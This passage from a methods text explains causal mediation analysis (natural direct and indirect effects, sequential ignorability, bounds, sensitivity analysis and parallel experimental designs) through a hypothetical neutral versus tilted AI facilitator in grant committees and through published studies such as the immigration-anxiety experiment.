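| tilted | no | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| tilted | yes | 70 | 56 | 80% |

In total, 36 committees with the neutral AI chose A, compared with 68 with the tilted AI, so the total effect is 32 points. The fact came up more often with the tilted AI, and committees that heard it chose A more often, so some of the 32 points probably arose because the fact came up more often.

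### Natural indirect and direct effects

Let t = 1 stand for the tilted AI and t = 0 for the neutral one. For each committee, M(t) is 1 if the fact would come up with version t and 0 if it would not. Y(t, m) is 1 if the committee would choose A with version t and with the fact raised (m = 1) or not raised (m = 0). With version t, the committee's actual decision is Y(t, M(t)), so the total effect is

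Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The *natural indirect effect* changes the mediator as the AI would change it and keeps the AI itself fixed:

δ(t) = Y(t, M(1)) − Y(t, M(0))

For t = 1, this is the difference between the decision with the tilted AI and the decision the committee would make with the same AI if the fact came up only when it would have come up with the neutral one. The *natural direct effect* switches the AI and keeps the mediator at the value it would take under one version:

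ζ(t) = Y(1, M(t)) − Y(0, M(t))

It includes everything else about the AI, such as its wording, its timing and its choice of other facts. This notation follows *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011). Researchers estimate averages of these effects over many committees, as they do for the total effect.

The word "natural" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), he chose it because the mediator can vary from unit to unit as it naturally would. But in a controlled direct effect, the experimenter sets the mediator to the same value for everyone.

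### The outcome nobody observes

To find δ(1), an analyst needs the average of Y(1, M(0)), the decision with the tilted AI when the fact comes up only as it would with the neutral AI. Committees with the tilted AI reveal Y(1, M(1)), and committees with the neutral AI reveal Y(0, M(0)). The averages of these two outcomes are enough to estimate the total effect. But no group of committees reveals Y(1, M(0)), because none meets with both the tilted AI and the neutral AI's pattern of facts. Adding more committees doesn't solve this problem. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, consider it more severe than the usual problem in causal inference because the outcome is never observed for any group.

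Mediation analysis fills the gap with data from other committees. To keep the counting simple, suppose the tilted AI never prevents the fact from coming up. Of its 100 committees, 30 never hear the fact, 30 would have heard it with either version, and 40 hear it only because the AI is tilted. If the fact came up only where it would have with the neutral AI, nothing would change for the first 60, but the other 40 would decide with the tilted AI and without the fact.

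The analysis assumes that these 40 would then have chosen A as often as the 30 that really did not hear the fact, which is 40 percent of the time. It also assumes that the 30 that would have heard it anyway chose A at the same 80 percent rate as all 70 that heard it, since nobody can tell which 30 they are. The expected number choosing A is

30 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4 = 52

so the average of Y(1, M(0)) is 52 percent.

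This borrowing requires sequential ignorability, the assumption that the treatment is as good as randomly assigned, and that the mediator is too, given the treatment and background. The 52 percent depends heavily on this assumption. If we rely only on the randomization of the AI, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto's formula for the possible range of δ(1) gives −32 to 68 points here. That range is as wide as it could be, because Y(1, M(0)) could average anything from 0 to 100 percent. Even if we assume the tilted AI never suppresses the fact, the range is −14 to 40 points, so we still can't tell from the data whether the fact helped A or hurt it.

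### Half of the effect, or a quarter

If the assumption holds, the same calculation gives 44 percent for Y(0, M(1)), the neutral AI with the tilted AI's pattern of facts. The four averages are:

| | Fact comes up as with the neutral AI | Fact comes up as with the tilted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI | 36% | 44% |
| Tilted AI | 52% | 68% |

The indirect effect is 68 − 52 = 16 points with the tilted AI held fixed and 44 − 36 = 8 points with the neutral AI held fixed. If this one fact represented the AI's whole choice of facts, selection would account for 50 percent of the total effect by the first calculation and 25 percent by the second.

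The two figures differ because the fact adds 40 points for A when the AI is tilted and 20 when it is neutral. Perhaps the tilted wording makes the clinic sound redundant once members know about the hospital's plan. A foundation that already has the tilted AI and wants to know what it would gain by making the fact come up less often needs the 16-point figure. A foundation that has a neutral AI and wants to know the effect of raising the fact more often needs the 8-point figure.

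The total effect is the sum of an indirect effect and the direct effect for the opposite version. The direct effect is 52 − 36 = 16 points with the neutral AI's pattern of facts and 68 − 44 = 24 points with the tilted AI's. Adding the indirect effect for the tilted AI (16) to the direct effect for the neutral pattern (16) gives 32 points, as does adding the indirect effect for the neutral AI (8) to the direct effect for the tilted pattern (24). Using the tilted version for both effects gives 16 + 24 = 40, which is 8 points too high.

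You can't tell from the name alone which version an author has used. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines the indirect effect with the treatment held at its starting value, which gives 8 points. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its new value, which gives 16. James Robins and Sander Greenland had earlier called that second version the "total indirect effect", a more helpful name because this version includes the extra force the fact has when the AI is tilted.

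Neither figure is quite the effect of the selection channel as this reference defines it. If the AI also left out the tutoring program's budget overrun, the direct effect includes the effect of that omission. The indirect effect may include some of the effect of framing, since a slanted remark about the clinic could prompt a member to bring up the hospital's plan. Coders can reduce this second problem by recording whether the AI or a member raised the fact first.

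### The older regression method

Researchers usually estimate indirect effects with a simpler method, which the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularized in 1986. It uses two linear regressions, with T for the AI version:

M = a₀ + aT + error

Y = b₀ + c′T + bM + error

Here a is the AI's effect on the mediator, and b is the difference in the outcome associated with a one-unit difference in the mediator when the AI version is the same. The *product of coefficients*, a × b, is the estimated indirect effect, and c′ is the estimated direct effect.

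In the committee data, a is 0.40, because the fact came up in 70 percent of committees with the tilted AI and 30 percent with the neutral one. The regression estimates only one b, so it averages the fact's two effects, 20 and 40 points, to 0.30. The product of a and b is 0.12, or 12 points, which is 37.5 percent of the total effect and matches neither natural indirect effect.

The product falls exactly halfway between the two indirect effects only because of the numbers in this example. The regression gives more weight to the AI version under which the mediator varies more, and the mediator varies equally whether the fact comes up in 30 percent or 70 percent of committees. If the fact came up in 90 percent of committees with the tilted AI, b would fall to 0.26 and the product would be 15.6 points, while the two indirect effects would be 12 and 24. The weights come from least squares and are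 unrelated to the foundation's question.

Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, set out when the product of coefficients is a valid estimate. Sequential ignorability must hold, both relationships must be linear, and the treatment and mediator must not interact, so that δ(1) = δ(0). If committees that had the tilted AI and heard the fact chose A 60 percent of the time instead of 80, the fact would add 20 points with either version of the AI. Both indirect effects and the product of coefficients would then be 8 points.

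An analyst can remove the no-interaction condition by adding a term d × T × M to the second regression. The indirect effect becomes a(b + dt). With b = 0.20 and d = 0.20, this gives the correct values of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for the neutral AI and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the tilted one. But with 200 committees, a true interaction of 20 points would be statistically significant in only about 27 percent of experiments, so an analyst who drops the term whenever it isn't significant will usually report a single figure of around 12 points.

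This choice can matter even when the interaction looks negligible, as it did when Imai, Keele and Tingley reanalyzed a real experiment, JOBS II. The trial assigned 1,801 unemployed workers to either job-search workshops or a booklet of tips. The mediator was the workers' confidence in their ability to look for a job, and the outcome was depression on a scale from 1 to 5. The product of coefficients gave an indirect effect of −0.016, about a third of the total effect of −0.047. With an interaction in the model, the indirect effect was −0.014 with the workshops held fixed and −0.021 with the booklet held fixed, or 30 and 45 percent of the total. Imai and colleagues found little evidence of an interaction. The total effect was not statistically significant, so these percentages deserve little weight.

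Baron and Kenny's approach also includes a series of checks, one of which can end an analysis too early. It requires the treatment to affect the outcome before anyone looks for a mediator. Suppose the tilted AI's wording annoyed members, so that only 15 percent of its committees chose A without the fact and 45 percent with it. Then 36 percent of committees would choose A under either version, and the total effect would be zero. Yet the fact would still add 8 or 12 points, and everything else about the tilted AI would take away the same amount overall. An analyst who followed the checks would stop after finding no total effect and miss the two opposing effects.

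### The general formula and the simulation method

The calculation that gave 52 percent is a case of a general formula. Under sequential ignorability,

average of Y(t, M(t′)) = Σₘ E(Y | T = t, M = m) × P(M = m | T = t′)

The first factor is the share choosing A among committees that had version t and mediator value m. The second is how often that value occurs with version t′. For Y(1, M(0)), the sum is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.52. If committees differ in background, such as how many members favored A before the AI spoke, the analyst applies the formula separately to each kind of committee and averages the results. The formula allows for nonlinear relationships and interactions.

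Simple counting works when the mediator is a yes or no. It stops working when the mediator is, for example, the number of times the AI restated a proposal, as in the conversation that Parisi and colleagues describe, because too few committees share each value. Imai, Keele and Tingley use simulation instead:

1. Fit one model that predicts the mediator from the AI version and the committee's background, and another that predicts the decision from the AI version, the mediator and the background.
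2. Draw new coefficients for both models at random, within the uncertainty of the estimates.
3. For each committee, simulate the mediator under both AI versions. Then simulate the decision twice with the same AI version, once with each mediator value, and average the differences over all committees.
4. Repeat the drawing and simulating about 1,000 times. The average of the results is the estimate, and the middle 95 percent of them form the confidence interval.

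For one committee, the first model might produce three restatements with the neutral AI and seven with the tilted one. If the second model gives A, with the tilted AI, a 55 percent chance after three restatements and a 70 percent chance after seven, this committee adds 15 points on average to the sum for δ(1).

The two models can take almost any form. For models without a convenient formula for their uncertainty, the analyst instead refits both models to many random resamples of the data. Tingley, Yamamoto and colleagues describe free software for these analyses in *mediation*. The software is easy to use, but this carries a risk because the simulation accounts for chance error in the coefficients while assuming that the models have the right form and that sequential ignorability holds.

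Chance error alone is large in the committee example. With 200 committees, the 95 percent interval for the indirect effect is roughly 7 to 25 points with the tilted AI held fixed and −1 to 17 points with the neutral AI held fixed. An experiment of that size could not reliably distinguish a share of 50 percent from a share of 25 percent.

### Anxiety and news about immigration

The best-known application of these methods to framing began with *What Triggers Public Opposition to Immigration?* (Brader, Valentino and Suhay, 2008). The researchers showed white, non-Latino US adults a mock newspaper story that emphasized either the costs or the benefits of immigration and featured an immigrant from either Mexico or Russia. A graphic artist put two different heads on the same body so that the photographs otherwise matched. A control group read about cell phones and car crashes. In all, 354 people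 took part.

Stories about the costs of immigration increased opposition to it more when they featured the Mexican immigrant than the Russian one. Brader and colleagues considered whether this was because readers came to believe immigration was more harmful or because the story made them anxious. After reading, people rated how anxious, worried and angry they felt about immigration, and the researchers added the answers into a scale from 0 to 9. When the immigrant was Mexican, people who read about costs scored 1.8 points higher than people who read about benefits. When he was Russian, the difference was only about a sixth as large. Emphasizing costs also increased belief in harm, but that increase did not depend significantly on which immigrant was pictured.

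Brader and colleagues then followed Baron and Kenny's approach. When they added anxiety to the model of whether people wanted less immigration, the coefficient for the combination of costs and the Mexican immigrant fell from 0.49 to 0.20. Adding perceived harm left it almost unchanged, at 0.48. They concluded that the effect worked through anxiety and not through perceived harm. They acknowledged that their scale may measure negative feelings in general, since they could not separate anxiety from anger.

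In their reanalysis, Imai and colleagues compared people who read the story about costs and the Mexican immigrant with people who read any of the other three immigration stories. The treatment raised the probability of wanting less immigration by 19.5 percentage points. Using the simulation method, they estimated that 10.5 of these points, or about 54 percent, came through anxiety.

The product of coefficients was 0.347. If this were a change in probability, it would be 34.7 percentage points, which is more than the whole effect, so everything other than anxiety would have had to reduce opposition. The error comes from multiplying coefficients on different scales. The outcome model was an ordered probit, so its coefficients are shifts on an unobserved scale of opposition. A shift of 0.347 on that scale changes a probability by at most about 14 points, and by less when the probability is near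 0 or 100 percent. For the four outcomes that Imai and colleagues checked, the product was about three to ten times as large as the indirect effect.

The 54 percent figure is much less certain than it sounds. The 95 percent intervals are 4.8 to 17.0 points for the indirect effect and 6.7 to 32.4 for the total effect. An indirect effect of 10.5 points would be about a third of the largest total in that range and larger than the smallest. The estimate also assumes that anxiety is as good as random among people who read the same kind of story. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto simulated a population that matched the experiment's data and found that, without this assumption, randomizing the story could only place the indirect effect, with the treatment held fixed, between −17.5 and 82.5 points.

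An online guide, *Model-based causal mediation analysis*, runs the software on the same experiment, with sending Congress a message against immigration as the outcome. The indirect effect is 7.9 points with the control stories held fixed and 8.0 with the treatment story held fixed. The two estimates could hardly have differed much, because the model has no interaction between story and anxiety. A model without an interaction would also give two similar indirect effects for the committee data, so the results would not show the gap between 25 and 50 percent.

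## The assumptions mediation analysis needs, and how they fail

The estimates of 16 and 8 points for the hospital's plan come from comparing committees that heard about the plan with committees that did not. Randomizing the AI does not make these two groups alike, so the analysis has to assume they are.

### What sequential ignorability requires

The assumption has two parts. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) gives a formal version. Let T be the AI version, X what the analyst knows about a committee from before the AI spoke, and ⊥ "is independent of". Then

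Treatment condition: {Y(t′, m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given X

Mediator condition: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t), given T = t and X

for every combination of t, t′ and m. Every kind of committee must also have some chance of getting either AI, and some chance of raising the fact or not raising it with either one.

The treatment condition requires that the choice of AI be unrelated to what the committee would discuss or decide. Choosing the AI by coin toss ensures this. The mediator condition requires that, among committees with the same background and the same AI, whether the fact comes up be unrelated to how inclined the committee was to choose A, as if a second coin toss had decided whether anyone would mention the hospital's plan.

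In a real chat, the members decide whether a fact comes up. According to *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012), an experimenter can't enforce the mediator condition even by randomizing. If the experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether the fact comes up, they would learn what effect it has but could no longer see when it comes up naturally.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that these conditions are enough to calculate the average indirect effect, but they warn that the conditions may be too strong in many applications.

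### Curious members

Suppose half of the committees have a curious member, who reads beyond the two applications. Such people are more likely to know about the hospital's plan. They are also more likely to favor A, because they have read the research on tutoring. The 200 committees could then break down like this:

| AI | Curious member? | Committees | Chose A after hearing the fact | Chose A without hearing it |
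|---|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | no | 50 | (none heard it) | 11 of 50 |
| neutral | yes | 50 | 15 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| tilted | no | 50 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 30 |
| tilted | yes | 50 | 48 of 50 | (all heard it) |

These numbers add up to the data in the original example. With the tilted AI, for instance, 70 committees heard the fact and 56 of them chose A. But in the two rows that allow a comparison, committees chose A equally often with and without the fact (50 percent in one row, 40 percent in the other). If the same is true of the other two rows, the indirect effect is zero, but an analyst who doesn't know about the curious members will still report 16 and 8 points.

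Randomization balanced the groups, giving each AI 50 committees with a curious member. That balance disappears when the analyst looks only at committees that heard the fact. All 30 of those committees with the neutral AI had a curious member, compared with 50 of the 70 with the tilted AI.

Simonsohn (2022) explains this well in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, with an experiment that assigns weekly quizzes to some calculus students. If two students studied for the same number of hours and only one had quizzes, the one without quizzes probably likes math more and will probably do better on the exam. So among students who studied equally long, quizzes look harmful even if they help. In his simulated data, the standard analysis attributes 100 percent of the effect to the mediator, when the mediator carries none of it. Simonsohn thinks the problem probably affects the vast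 majority of published mediation analyses.

An analyst who had recorded curiosity before the AI spoke, for example by counting members' questions, could compare committees within each row. But there may be other traits nobody thought to record.

Conversations are especially prone to this problem because people influence what their partners say to them. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation through Text* (Tierney and Volfovsky, 2021) analyzes a study that randomly paired Democrats with Republicans to chat about gun control or immigration. Among the 819 people who finished a conversation, a one-standard-deviation increase in the partner's politeness was associated with 0.069 standard deviations more depolarization. But assigning partners at random did not randomize how polite they were. Friendly people may get politer replies and also be readier to soften their views.

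### Confounders that the AI changes

Curiosity exists before the AI speaks, so the analyst can at least try to measure it and adjust for it. Mood is harder to deal with. Suppose the tilted AI's cheerful messages put members in a good mood, which makes them feel more generous toward the tutoring program. It also makes them talk more, so the hospital's plan is more likely to come up. Mood is then a confounder that the AI changed, and Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto point out that the analysis can't handle such a confounder even when researchers have measured it.

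The difficulty is with Y(1, M(0)), the decision a committee would make with the tilted AI if the fact came up as it would with the neutral one. Suppose 80 of 100 committees would be cheerful with the tilted AI and 40 of 100 with the neutral AI. Each committee's decision depends on its mood with the tilted AI, but M(0) depends on its mood with the neutral AI, so the analyst needs to know how the two moods are related. All 40 committees that would be cheerful with the neutral AI could be among the 80, or only 20 of them could, and the data would look the same either way.

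The AI's other channels can cause the same problem. The tilted AI's messages vary, so some committees get a stronger slant than others. If a stronger slant both prompts members to mention the hospital's plan and sways their votes directly, the analysis will count part of the effect of framing as an effect of the fact.

Mediators can also cause one another. Suppose the tilted AI tends to speak earlier than the neutral one, and an early message changes which facts come up. To keep things simple, let the effects along the different paths add up to the total of 32 points:

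| Path from the tilted AI to choosing A | Points |
|---|---|
| Earlier message, which makes the fact come up | 10 |
| Earlier message, without involving the fact | 4 |
| Fact comes up for other reasons | 6 |
| Everything else | 12 |

The effect through timing is 14 points and the effect through the fact is 16. An analyst who reported them separately would appear to explain 30 of the 32 points, but timing and the fact together account for only 20, because both figures include the first path. In practice the 16 would also be wrong, because timing, which the AI changed, affects both the fact and the decision. Some methods, including one by Imai and Yamamoto, can handle several related mediators, but they need additional assumptions.

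### Coding errors

Coders also have to decide whether the fact came up. Suppose they miss it in one of every five committees where a member mentioned it, perhaps because the member only wrote "the county's doing teeth anyway". The estimated indirect effect falls from 16 points to about 9 with the tilted AI held fixed, and from 8 to about 6 with the neutral AI held fixed. The total effect is still 32 points, so the estimated direct effect rises by the same amount in each case.

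Errors can also make the indirect effect look too large. If coders can see how the committee voted, they may search harder for the fact in committees that chose A, which creates a link between the fact and the vote. Coders therefore need transcripts that stop before the vote.

Córdova and colleagues had two people independently code 22 percent of their transcripts to see how well the two agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.66 for messages that expressed agreement with a choice to 0.79 for messages that gave specific information. That is decent for chat messages but leaves room for errors of the size in the example. Kappa also counts it as agreement when both coders miss the same vague remark.

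### A condition no experiment can check

The mediator condition contains both t and t′, and the two can differ. To calculate Y(1, M(0)), an analyst has to assume that what a committee would decide with the tilted AI is unrelated to whether the same committee would raise the fact with the neutral AI. This assumption is called the *cross-world* condition because it connects two situations that can't both happen to one committee.

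It can fail without leaving a trace in the data. Suppose half of the committees have a careful reader. With the neutral AI, the fact comes up only in those committees, and 20 percent of committees choose A whether it comes up or not. With the tilted AI, the fact comes up only in a randomly chosen half of committees, where the AI posts it. With this AI, committees with a careful reader choose A if they see the fact and B if they don't, while committees without one always choose B.

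The fact comes up in half of the committees with either AI. With the tilted AI, half of the committees that see the fact choose A and none of the others do, so 25 percent choose A overall. The standard formula gives the same figure for Y(1, M(0)), 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 25 percent, and so an indirect effect of zero.

The true figure for Y(1, M(0)) is 50 percent. Under the neutral AI's pattern, the fact appears in exactly those committees that have a careful reader, and all of those committees would choose A with the tilted AI. The true indirect effect is 25 − 50 = −25 points.

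A second experiment that decided by coin toss whether each committee saw the fact wouldn't reveal the mistake. It would again find 50 percent and 0 percent with the tilted AI, and 20 percent in both cases with the neutral AI. Thomas Richardson and James Robins discuss such experiments in a comment printed with the paper by Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto. They explain that the experiment can test the mediator condition for t = t′, which involves only one AI version, if setting the fact works like the fact coming up by itself. But they write that no consistent test exists for the cross-world condition.

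*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) also gives a practical case in which the condition fails even though the treatment changed no confounder. In the committee example, the analyst could fix the problem by recording which committees have a careful reader, but could not tell from the results that this was needed. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls the cross-world condition the most controversial of the independence assumptions that the analysis needs. Analysts can define direct and indirect effects that do not require it. One approach, which *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes, supposes that an experimenter could change two components of the treatment separately.

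### Why the bounds always include zero

An analyst who wants to assume only that the AI was randomized can calculate bounds, the range of indirect effects that fit the data. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto give formulas for a yes/no mediator and a yes/no outcome. Write p(y, m | t) for the share of committees with AI version t that had decision y (1 for A) and mediator m. For the effect with the tilted AI held fixed, the lower bound is the largest of

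−p(0,0|1) − p(0,1|1)

−p(0,1|1) − p(0,1|0) − p(1,1|0)

−p(0,0|0) − p(0,0|1) − p(1,0|0)

and the upper bound is the smallest of

p(1,0|1) + p(1,1|1)

p(0,1|0) + p(1,1|0) + p(1,1|1)

p(0,0|0) + p(1,0|0) + p(1,0|1)

In the original committee data, the first three come to −0.32, −0.44 and −0.88, and the last three to 0.68, 0.86 and 0.82. The largest of the first three and the smallest of the last three give the range of −32 to 68 points reported earlier. With the neutral AI held fixed, the range is −36 to 64 points.

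No share can be negative, so the lower bound can't be above zero and the upper bound can't be below it. The range includes zero whatever the results are and however many committees take part. This is because it is always possible, as with the curious members, that the fact changed nobody's vote and that the committees that raised it were already more inclined to choose A.

Ruling out a direct effect is just as hard. *Topics III*, a set of lecture slides on experiments, describes a simulated population in which a treatment has a 64-point effect, all through the mediator. Even with plenty of data, an analysis that doesn't assume sequential ignorability can't establish this, because the data also fit an entirely direct effect.

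The slides also include a more extreme case, in which the averages hide the mediator's role completely. Translated to the committees, it looks like this:

| Half of the committees | AI | Fact comes up? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the hospital's plan as a reason to skip the clinic | neutral | no | B |
| | tilted | yes | A |
| Take the plan as proof that the county needs dentists | neutral | yes | B |
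| | tilted | no | A |

In the first half of the committees, the tilted AI gets members to bring up the plan, which moves them to A. In the other half, members would have brought up the plan themselves and chosen B because of it, but the tilted AI distracts them from it. Every committee chooses A with the tilted AI and B with the neutral one, and the difference is always due to whether the plan comes up. The indirect effect is 100 points.

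But the fact comes up in half of the committees with either AI, so the AI's average effect on the mediator is zero. Raising the fact would move half of the committees toward A and half toward B, so its average effect on the decision is also zero. The product of these two effects is zero, so the regression attributes all 100 points to the direct effect. The bounds run from 0 to 100 points, so they include the right answer but are not very informative.

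Real committees will rarely be this symmetrical, but milder versions are more plausible. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto note that the average indirect effect can be negative even when the treatment raises the mediator on average and the mediator raises the outcome on average.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The bounds allow for confounding of any strength, including strengths nobody would believe. *Sensitivity analysis* asks how strong the confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. The version that Imai, Keele and Yamamoto propose works with the two linear regressions behind the product of coefficients. Let ρ be the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the mediator and those on the decision. Sequential ignorability makes ρ zero. For other values,

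indirect effect = a × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here a is the AI's effect on the mediator (0.40 in the committee data). Among committees with the same AI, s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of the decision and the mediator (0.47 and 0.46), and r is the correlation between the decision and the mediator (0.29).

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 6 |
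| 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −5 |

The estimated indirect effect of 12 points falls to zero when ρ reaches 0.29, and its confidence interval would include zero at a smaller ρ. A correlation is easier to judge when translated into a trait that committees might have. Having a curious member is a confounder of exactly this strength. It makes a committee 60 points more likely to raise the fact and, averaged over the two AIs, 42 points more likely to choose A. Few traits would have such large effects on both. If half of the committees had a trait that raised each chance by 30 points, an indirect effect of about 8 points would still remain.

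So in this example the fact probably matters, if the main worry is a trait members already had. The analysis can't show what ρ is, and it isn't designed for confounders that the AI changed, such as mood.

Tierney and Volfovsky had a different problem, because their control group had no conversations in which to measure politeness. They asked how much politer a conversation would have to be than what the control group would otherwise have experienced to produce a statistically significant indirect effect. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations would be enough, and the indirect effect would then be about 4 percent of the total. A difference of 0.23, the gap in politeness between conversations about immigration and about gun control, would make it about 10 percent. The same method could help researchers who compare an AI facilitator with no AI, where half of the groups have no AI messages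 to code. But these figures are valid only if the link between politeness and depolarization is causal, so the method doesn't solve the problem of friendly people.

### The critics and the defense

In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), the political scientists John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha argued that mediation analysis brings back the confounding that experiments are supposed to remove, because nobody randomized the mediator. Bullock and Green repeated the criticism in their comment on the paper by Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto. They doubt that any experimental design will let social scientists estimate direct and indirect effects convincingly. Mediators in social science are often beliefs or feelings, and researchers can hardly measure or change one without also measuring or changing others. Bullock and Green would rather study separately how a treatment affects possible mediators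 and how changes in those mediators affect the outcome.

In their reply, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto accept that the assumptions are untestable, but write that few valid studies would be left in the social and medical sciences if that were enough to dismiss a study. They recommend bounds and sensitivity analysis to show how much the results depend on the assumptions. They also think that scientists want to understand how a process works naturally, and that effects defined by setting the mediator to a fixed value don't show this.

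The reply is a good reason to ask the question, but a weaker reason to report a single percentage, such as "54 percent of the effect came through anxiety", without the range of answers that other plausible assumptions would give. The foundation also may not need the natural effects. If it wants to know what would happen if every committee had to hear about the hospital's plan, it needs the effect of that rule, which it can test directly.

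### Testing only the first step

Most political scientists seem to side with the critics, at least in practice. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) reviewed 487 empirical papers that three leading political science journals published in 2022 and 2023, in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*. Of these, 161 tested a causal mechanism quantitatively, and only 16 of the 161 used formal mediation analysis. About 40 percent used an *intermediate outcome test*, which checks only whether the treatment changed the mediator. For example, researchers in Chile randomly assigned students to tour a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship. The tour increased support for democratic institutions and stirred up emotions, and the researchers took this as evidence that emotions were an important part of the explanation.

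Green, Ha and Bullock had recommended something like this to rule out mechanisms. If a treatment doesn't change a possible mediator, researchers can begin to argue that the mediator doesn't explain the effect. They warned that this assumes the treatment affects everyone similarly, but Blackwell and colleagues found no users of the test who mentioned the assumption.

The algebra shows why it matters. Let c be the share of committees in which the tilted AI makes the fact come up, and d the share in which it keeps the fact from coming up. Then

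effect on the mediator = c − d

indirect effect = c × (effect of the fact in the first group) − d × (effect of the fact in the second group)

In the symmetrical example, c and d are both one half, and the fact's effects are +1 and −1. The effect on the mediator is zero, but the indirect effect is ½ + ½ = 1. So the test can't rule out a mechanism, nor can it establish one, because the AI may make a fact come up more often even though that fact changes nobody's vote.

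The test can rule out a mechanism if d is zero, meaning that the AI never keeps the fact from coming up. A small effect on the mediator then implies a small indirect effect, because the indirect effect can't be larger in size than the effect on the mediator. Whether d is zero depends on the case. A text written to make people angry is unlikely to calm anyone down, but a confident AI summary could easily convince some members that there is nothing left to add. Researchers can look for kinds of groups in which the AI lowers the mediator, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

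Even when d is zero, an effect on the mediator doesn't show the direction of the indirect effect, so the range for the committee data still ran from −14 to 40 points under that assumption.

The transcript analysis by Córdova and colleagues is also an intermediate outcome test, and it shows how little such a test can settle. The table compares their 138 groups by whether the AI was absent, messaged members privately or addressed the whole group:

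| | No AI | Private AI | Group AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that agreed on the right candidate | 32.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Private facts disclosed about that candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages expressing agreement, compared with no AI | | +57% | +59% |
| Groups where two or three members had enough facts to identify that candidate | 18 of 46 | 13 of 46 | 23 of 46 |

The group AI may have helped by getting members to share what they knew, but disclosure doesn't seem to explain all of the private AI's equal gain. Both AIs raised accuracy by 24 points. The group AI increased disclosure by 0.6 facts (one-tailed p = 0.014), while the private AI increased it by only 0.2, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.188). If disclosure explained all of the group AI's effect, each extra fact would be worth 40 points. At that rate, disclosure would account for only 8 of the private AI's 24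 points.

The comparison doesn't rule out disclosure as the main explanation either. The difference in disclosure between the two AIs was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). With 46 groups per condition, true accuracy could differ by up to about 20 points in either direction even though accuracy in the sample was equal.

Among groups with few facts to work with, those with an AI also did better. Where at most one member had enough facts to identify the right candidate, 6 of 28 groups without an AI agreed on that candidate, compared with 15 of 33 with the private AI and 10 of 23 with the group AI. This suggests the AI did more than bring out information. But the comparison selects groups by what their members knew after the AI got involved, so the groups may differ in other ways, like the committees with and without a curious member.

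Agreement is another possible explanation. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right person, so an AI that merely made unanimous votes more common could have raised the score without improving anyone's judgment. Messages expressing agreement increased by almost 60 percent with either AI, which fits the equal accuracy better than disclosure does. But nobody randomized agreement, and members may have expressed it more often because they had already found the right person.

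## Experiments that intervene on the channel itself

The estimates for the hospital's plan depended on untestable assumptions because nobody had randomized whether the plan came up. An experimenter can randomize that too, or change the AI's messages one component at a time.

### Randomizing both the AI and the fact

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose several designs that intervene on the mediator. In the *parallel design*, the experimenter randomly splits the committees between two experiments. The first randomizes only the AI and does not intervene in the discussion. The second randomizes both the AI and whether the hospital's plan comes up.

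The second experiment would expose the problem with the curious members, who favored tutoring anyway and also tended to know about the plan. If the plan changed nobody's vote, 68 percent of committees would choose A with the tilted AI and 36 percent with the neutral one, whether or not the plan came up. Suppose the experiment instead confirms the rates in the original table:

| | Plan never comes up | Plan always comes up |
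|---|---|---|
| Neutral AI | 30% | 50% |
| Tilted AI | 40% | 80% |
| Controlled direct effect | 10 points | 30 points |

The bottom row gives the AI's effect with the plan fixed one way for every committee.

The parallel design estimates the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect of 32 points. This works only if the AI and the plan do not interact, meaning that switching the AI changes each committee's decision by the same amount whether or not the plan is raised. These committees violate that assumption, so there are two different direct effects, and the calculation averages them according to how often the plan is raised in the second experiment. If the experimenter raises it in half of the committees, the estimated indirect effect is 32 − 20 = 12 points. If the experimenter raises it in a quarter of them, the estimate is 32 − 15 = 17 points, even though the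 AI is the same.

Two equal direct effects would support the assumption but not prove it, because the averages can match even when individual committees violate it. When the assumption holds, the parallel design can work where the regression method fails. In the earlier symmetrical example, the AI makes no difference once the plan is fixed, so the direct effect is zero and the design correctly attributes all 100 points to the plan.

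An analyst who doesn't want to rule out interactions can still calculate bounds. With the tilted AI held fixed, the indirect effect of the plan lies between −2 and 48 points, compared with −32 to 68 from the first experiment alone.

These experiments assume that the manipulation has no side effects. A fact the experimenter introduces must have the same effect as it would if it came up unprompted, but members may trust a colleague who mentions the hospital's plan more than they trust a chat notice about it. Keeping the plan out of the discussion is also hard if members already know about it, so a hidden-profile task, where the experimenter decides who knows what, is more suitable than a real grant decision.

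Imai and colleagues discuss a brain study that came close to meeting this condition. Participants accepted or rejected offers to divide a sum of money while magnetic pulses changed the activity of a brain region that may regulate selfish impulses. Everyone wore the same device, and nobody knew whether they were receiving the pulses. But the pulses affected responses to fair offers less than responses to unfair ones, so the study probably violated the no-interaction assumption.

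### The eliminated effect

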